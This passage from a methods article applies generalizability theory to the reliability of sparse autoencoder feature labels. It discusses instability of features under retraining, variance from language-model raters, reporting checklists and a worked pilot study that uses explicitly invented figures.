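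Van der Ben and colleagues also used a single activation threshold for each language model, 0.1 for Pythia and 100 for Apertus, and no human raters, so their results can't be used to compare the effect of a new draw with that of a new threshold or rater. A study could add human raters at modest cost by having the same few people judge a subset of the features on every corpus.

### Features that change when an SAE is retrained

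All of these components describe the features of already trained SAEs. If a researcher retrains an SAE from a different random initialization, some of the original features have no counterpart in the new SAE. Extra draws or raters cannot show whether the labels of those features would have stayed the same, because the new SAE has no matching features to label.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some feature in the other SAE was at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. They call the first group stable and the second unstable.

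Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The share also depends on the SAE's design. A standard SAE had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. BatchTopK, the main design in the study of label scores, had about as many unstable features as the SAEs in the main experiment.

Stable features generally had higher detection scores than unstable ones. They also had 4.5 times as many perfect scores, but if that ratio compares raw counts, it means little, because there were about five times as many stable features. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell from the label alone which group a feature belonged to with 88% accuracy.

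A study that includes only features with a match in a retrained SAE will therefore tend to overestimate how well labels fit. If the study includes all features, retraining becomes a facet with missing scores, mostly for features that are harder to label.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features seldom recur across SAEs, but together they occupy much the same region of activation space in each one. This explains some of the missing matches. In a small artificial example, the researchers placed 20 known features in a shared plane and 80 others in general positions. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly each time, but features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. Many pairs of directions can describe the same plane, and each training run may settle on a different pair. For features like these, it may be better to measure the region than the individual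 direction.

High label scores on new passages don't guarantee that features will recur when an SAE is retrained. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high detection scores, but few of their features recurred.

The amount of training data also changes which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict one-to-one match after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. This matching rule is stricter than a single cosine threshold, so the percentages are not comparable with those for GPT-2. The difference in data probably doesn't explain all the missing matches, because two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens would probably not match completely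 either.

Average label scores did not reveal this change in features. SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher than the 500-million-token SAE and sometimes lower. An average can therefore stay about the same while most of the features change. That is acceptable when comparing training methods, but labels for one SAE may be a poor guide to the features of its replacement.

### Full G studies of language-model ratings

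Studies in other fields have fully crossed their facets. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 language models rate 189 interviews on a standard questionnaire, using five instructions, three answer formats and two versions of the transcript. Lin applied all 330 combinations to every interview, and could therefore estimate all 31 main effects and interactions.

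| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Language model | 30.0% |
| Language model by answer format | 15.8% |
| Person | 10.5% |
| Person by language model | 8.1% |
| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Language model by instruction | 4.2% |
| The other 24 components together | 17.8% |

Here the person, the object of measurement, has a separate share of the variance, so we can predict how reliable other designs would be. The next table gives the results when both versions of the transcript count equally.

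| Ratings averaged over | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability index |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one instruction, one format | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Five instructions | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Three formats | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Eleven models | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| All models, instructions and formats | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Adding models helps far more than adding instructions or formats. Even averaged over all three, the scores are much better for ranking people than for deciding who is above a fixed cut-off. Two reasonably accurate raters disagreed on 40% of people at the usual cut-off, but on only 18% when each picked the same number of highest-scoring people.

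Some of the variation came from choices with no clinical meaning. One answer format used the letters A to D for increasingly frequent symptoms, and another reversed the order. The reversal changed a median of 20% of decisions, which probably contributed to the large interaction between model and format.

The rating model was the largest source of variance in Lin's results, which is a reason to vary the scorer in studies of labels. Van der Ben and colleagues kept theirs fixed. However, Lin deliberately used a broad set of open models with at most 21 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. Larger models ranked people better, and the model component might be considerably smaller among current frontier models. Rating a person's depression is also a different task from predicting where a feature is active.

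In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two trained human raters and seven language models marked four pieces of writing by each of 30 students of Chinese. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the models. The models differed less than the human raters in average strictness, but they disagreed more about which students had done well. For the story-writing tasks, the residual variance was 0.311 for the models and 0.068 for the human raters.

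The study also measured how much agreement on one task overstates reliability. For a single rater marking one email task, the reliability coefficient was 0.85 for people and 0.65 for models when the result only had to hold for that task. It fell to 0.54 and 0.29 when the result had to hold for other email tasks too. The exact values are uncertain because the study had only 30 students and two human raters.

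## What a claim about a label should report

The raters in the study by Song and colleagues were much more reliable on one email task than across email tasks in general. A claim about labels can likewise be narrow or broad, and its scope determines which reliability figure the reader needs. The table covers three common kinds of claim.

| Claim | Object of measurement | Facets to vary | Figure to report |
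|---|---|---|---|
| "This unit represents X" | The unit | Datasets, draws, raters and labellers, at several fixed thresholds | Dependability index and standard error of the score, and how often other runs give an equivalent label |
| "Labelling method A is better than B" | The labelling method | Units, datasets, draws and raters | Average difference on the same units, and the smallest difference the study could detect |
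| "A given share of units is interpretable" | The layer or SAE | Units, datasets, draws and raters, at a fixed threshold and pass mark | The share, with an interval that covers all these facets |

For a claim about one unit, the standard error is more useful than the dependability index, which describes a whole set of units. The claim also applies to only one network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared language models of the same design that differed only in their random seed. Attention heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training in each model, but their positions varied more. A label for unit 4,127 in one network therefore can't be assumed to fit unit 4,127 in another.

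To compare labelling methods, a researcher treats the methods as the objects and the units as a facet. *Ask Which, Not How Good* does the same for systems tested on a benchmark, and gives the smallest difference between two systems that a study can detect:

$$\mathrm{MDD}_{95} \approx 1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2(\delta)}$$

Here $\sigma^2(\delta)$ is the relative error variance of one system's average score. Suppose the method-by-unit variance is 0.010, the method-by-dataset variance is 0.0004, the method-by-rater variance is 0.0003, and everything else is negligible. With 100 units, four datasets and three raters, the smallest detectable difference is 0.048. With 1,000 units it is 0.040, and adding more units would never bring it below 0.039. With only one dataset and one rater, that limit rises to 0.073.

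A claim about a share has a similar problem, because one generous rater can raise the share no matter how many units the study includes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows this with comparisons between chatbots. With 2,000 comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right answer only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from a single judge and prompt.

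### The Stability Check and the Minimum Reporting Checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for researchers who want to use label scores as evidence about SAE designs. The researchers repeat the scoring several times, varying one condition, by default the draw, and keeping everything else fixed. They then calculate an ICC, which should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between lists of top features, which should be at least twice the overlap expected by chance. Five draws on Pythia took only about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a pass as a minimum condition, not a guarantee of validity.

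Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five entries:

- the corpus, with its name, size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of draws
- the labelling model and its version
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist has no entry for the activation threshold, human raters or the scorer, although Lin's study of depression ratings suggests that the choice of scorer can matter a lot.

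The cut-offs are lenient for picking out individual features. The overlap rule requires two top-ten lists to share an average of only 0.8 features when there are 250 features, and about 0.01 when there are 16,384. An ICC of 0.5 is also lenient, because two top-ten lists from 250 features would share only about two features if the scores are normally distributed.

The ICC is the wrong figure for comparing SAE designs, because such comparisons use averages. Detection scores on Pythia, for example, fail the check across draws even though their average hardly changed. Scores can also have a high ICC while their average shifts between draws. Suppose stable differences between features have a variance of 0.09, each draw moves all the scores up or down together with a variance of 0.01, and there is no other error. The ICC is 0.9, but the averages from two draws typically differ by about 0.11, which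 could easily be larger than the difference between two designs.

Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that a lower ICC can be acceptable in some applications. Deriving the cut-off from the application from the start would be better. For example, to distinguish a label that scores 0.8 from one that scores 0.7, a researcher needs a standard error well below 0.1, whatever the ICC is.

Because scores vary with the corpus, labeller and sampling method, a standard choice of each would make papers easier to compare. Each paper should still report what happens under other reasonable settings, because results that agree under one setting may not hold under others. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices in an analysis of which parts of a model produce its behaviour on a task. About 73% of pairs of analyses led to different claims. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, attributed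 the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, attributed it to the late layers. If the whole field had adopted one of the analyses that point to the early layers, papers would agree and nobody would notice the conflict.

### The Mechanistic Validity criterion

The website Mechanistic Validity sets out criteria for claims about circuits, groups of network components that together carry out a computation. Its *Criterion M1 — Reliability* requires scores to be stable across samples of prompts, random seeds and checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved during training. Researchers recalculate the score on 100 random subsamples, each with 80% of the prompts, and the 95% interval should be no wider than 0.05. The standard deviation across at least three seeds should be no more than 0.02. A result with no estimate of variance fails the criterion.

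These cut-offs vary within the site. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* page sets the cut-off at an interval no more than 0.10 wide, or a correlation of at least 0.7 between two samples of prompts. A score with an interval 0.08 wide would pass on this page but fail on the other.

The method of subsampling also affects the width. If researchers draw the 80% subsamples without replacement, any two of them share most of their prompts. For an average score, the standard deviation across subsamples is then only half the true standard error:

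$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.8}{0.8}} = 0.5$$

An interval 0.05 wide would therefore represent a real uncertainty of about 0.10. According to the site's guide to measurement theory, the conventional cut-offs for reliability "are not universal laws".

Because the criterion concerns circuits, it doesn't cover activation thresholds, labellers or human raters. But two of the site's other rules would work well for labels. One requires a comparison with random and untrained baselines, which for labels could mean swapping labels between units and also labelling the features of an SAE trained on a network with random weights. The other requires researchers to name any check they skipped. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly asks interpretability researchers in general to state their null results, their uncertainty and the scope of their claims.

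### A sweep over 35 pairs of cut-offs

Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026), in *From Packets to Patterns*, give a useful example of how to report the way labels change with a cut-off. They trained an SAE on the activations of a network that processes encrypted smartphone traffic, and their main analysis used data from 25 students. To label a feature, they averaged the share of traffic in each category, such as streaming, over the 100 time windows that activated the feature most. They labelled a category "high" if its average was more than 1.5 times the overall mean, and "low" if it was less than 0.7 times.

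They then repeated the labelling with seven upper cut-offs and five lower ones, which makes 35 pairs. For nine of these pairs, the table shows how many of the 60 labels (12 features with five categories each) changed.

| Upper cut-off | Lower cut-off 0.60 | Lower cut-off 0.70 | Lower cut-off 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 5 | 10 |

For every pair, at least 83% of the labels stayed the same, and the median was 95%. The full grid is more informative than these summaries because it shows which changes to the cut-offs alter the most labels. For example, raising the lower cut-off to 0.80 changes five labels, while lowering it to 0.60 changes one.

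Mahmood and colleagues also cite the fact that no label switched between "high" and "low" as evidence of robustness, although such a switch was impossible. Under every pair of cut-offs, a "high" category averages more than 1.3 times the mean and a "low" one less than 0.8 times, and changing the cut-offs doesn't change those averages. The 60 labels also seem to include 12 for system traffic, which the researchers say they left unlabelled. If those 12 could never change, the lowest agreement would be 38 out of 48, or 79%.

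The sweep varied the rule for assigning labels but not the activation threshold, since all 35 pairs used the same 100 windows. Repeating it with the top 50 or 200 windows would also have tested the threshold, without requiring new data.

### A pilot study for a team of three

A small team can study thresholds, datasets, draws and raters together. Suppose three researchers want to know how well the labels of an SAE's features fit. All the figures for this example are invented. Their pilot has three steps:

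1. Pick 20 features at random and have a language model write one label for each. Set aside the passages it saw.
2. Choose four datasets: web text, encyclopaedia articles, news and novels. From each, take two draws of 20 passages for every feature. Five passages come from the strongest tenth of the feature's activations, five from the rest of the strongest half, five from the weaker half, and five from passages where the feature is inactive, including some near misses.
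3. Have three people and three language models mark whether the label fits each passage, without seeing the activations.

The pilot uses 20 × 4 × 2 × 20 = 3,200 combinations of label and passage. Three people make 9,600 judgements in total, which takes about 27 hours at ten seconds each, or about nine hours per person. The language models also make 9,600 judgements in total, in 480 calls of 20 passages.

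Raters mark only whether the label fits each passage, so the team can use the same answers to score the label at several thresholds, counting the strongest tenth of activations, the strongest half or all of them as active. Each score is the average of two shares: the share of active passages that fit the label, weighted by how common each range of activation is, and the share of inactive passages that don't fit it. A label that fits active and inactive passages equally often scores 0.5.

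The team should analyse people and language models separately, because pooling them could hide a difference. In Kishore's simulation, the models' average ratings correlated at 0.88 with the people's, and the overall averages were almost equal. Kishore found the models' bias towards long answers only by comparing the gap between model and human ratings with the length of each answer. The team could check in the same way whether language models are more generous than people towards broad labels.

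### From the pilot to the final design

Suppose the human ratings give these variance components when all activations count:

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Unit | 0.0080 |
| Dataset | 0.0005 |
| Rater | 0.0010 |
| Unit by dataset | 0.0030 |
| Draw, within unit and dataset | 0.0060 |
| Unit by rater | 0.0015 |
| Dataset by rater | 0.0002 |
| Unit by dataset by rater | 0.0008 |
| Residual | 0.0040 |

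The largest source of error is the draw of passages, so the team should judge new passages instead of having everyone judge the same ones. A decision study (D study) shows how much this helps. The standard errors are for absolute scores.

| Design | Human judgements per unit | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, one draw, one person | 20 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.130 |
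| One dataset, eight draws, three people judge everything | 480 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.075 |
| Four datasets, two draws each, three people judge everything (the pilot) | 480 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.052 |
| Four datasets, three draws each, a different person for each draw | 240 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.051 |
| Eight datasets, three draws each, a different person for each draw | 480 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.042 |

Giving each draw in a dataset to a different person matches the pilot's reliability with half as many judgements. Only the pilot has to be fully crossed, which limits the expense that researchers often object to in such studies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reaches a similar conclusion about a safety benchmark. Using three prompts and three judge models would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge.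 A full crossing with repeated runs would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only a further 5%.

The team settles on four datasets and three draws, with 100 features. That requires 24,000 human judgements, plus second opinions on a tenth of the passages to check agreement. The total is about 73 hours, or 24 per person. If all three people judged everything, it would take 200 hours.

The pilot used only four datasets and three people, so some of its variance components are imprecise. If the true unit-by-dataset variance is twice the estimate, the chosen design's generalizability coefficient falls from 0.79 to 0.73. The team should try several plausible values for the components before committing to a design, and recalculate them from the final data.

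### An invented sample report

The team might report its result for one feature like this. The feature, the methods and the results are all invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Feature 4,127 represents legal text in written English |
| Network | Layer 12 of Model M, version 1; SAE with 16,384 features |
| Datasets | Web text, encyclopaedia articles, news and novels; one million passages of 32 tokens from each |
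| Draws | Three per dataset, each with 15 active and five inactive passages; two of the inactive ones are near misses |
| Labeller | Language model L, version 3, with the published prompt and 20 examples |
| Raters | Three people, each judging one draw per dataset; three language models judging everything |
| Human agreement | When one person answered "fits", a second agreed 88% of the time; for "does not fit", 93% |
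| Pass mark | 0.75, chosen before the study |
| Baseline | Labels swapped between features scored 0.51 on average |
| Not tested | Other languages, program code, retrained SAEs, effects on the network's output |

| Activations counted | Score from people | Standard error | Score from language models | Draws that gave an equivalent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tenth | 0.93 | 0.040 | 0.94 | 12 of 12 |
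| Strongest half | 0.83 | 0.046 | 0.88 | 10 of 12 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.051 | 0.79 | 7 of 12 |

For the last column, the team had the labelling model write a new label from each draw and checked whether the new label led to nearly the same predictions as the original.

People thought the label fitted 55 of the 60 passages from the strongest tenth of activations, 12 of the 60 from the weaker half, and three of the 60 inactive passages. The data therefore support the claim that the feature's strong activations represent legal text. When all activations count, the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80, so it's unclear whether the label reaches the pass mark. A reader who saw only the language models' score of 0.79 would probably conclude that it does.

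The seven equivalent labels in the bottom row include all six from web text and encyclopaedia articles but only one of the six from news and novels. The team should therefore name the datasets in its claim or report a separate label for each.

A vague label could do well on some of these measures. Most draws would probably produce "text in complete sentences" again, and raters would agree about where it applies. Its score would still be close to 0.5, because it fits the inactive passages about as well as the active ones. A moderately broad label such as "formal writing" is harder to detect, since few of the inactive passages may be formal. Near misses help detect such labels, as does the share of ordinary text that they fit. If 2% of passages are legal text and the feature is active on 0.3% of all passages, at most 15% of legal passages can activate it. The label "legal text" is then too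 broad, even if it fits every passage that activates the feature.

### Shares and comparisons from the same study

The team could also estimate what share of the SAE's features have well-fitting labels, but counting the labels that pass would overestimate it. If the universe scores are normally distributed with an average of 0.65 and the variance from the pilot, about 13% of features truly exceed the pass mark of 0.75. Measurement error spreads out the observed scores, so with one dataset, one draw and one person, about 26% would be expected to pass. The final design reduces this to 16%. The team can correct for the remaining error by calculating the share from the estimated average and unit variance, if the normal distribution fits.

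The share of features that pass is uncertain partly because only a sample of features is tested. If 16 of 100 features pass, the standard error from sampling features is about four percentage points. The choice of datasets and raters can also raise or lower all the scores together. A typical shift would change the share from 16% to about 11% or 22%, and testing more features wouldn't make that shift smaller.

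To compare two labelling methods, the team would have the same people judge both methods' labels on the same passages, without knowing which method produced each label. If method A scores 0.03 higher on average and the smallest detectable difference is 0.048, the study hasn't shown either that A is better or that the methods are equally good. The team should report both figures.
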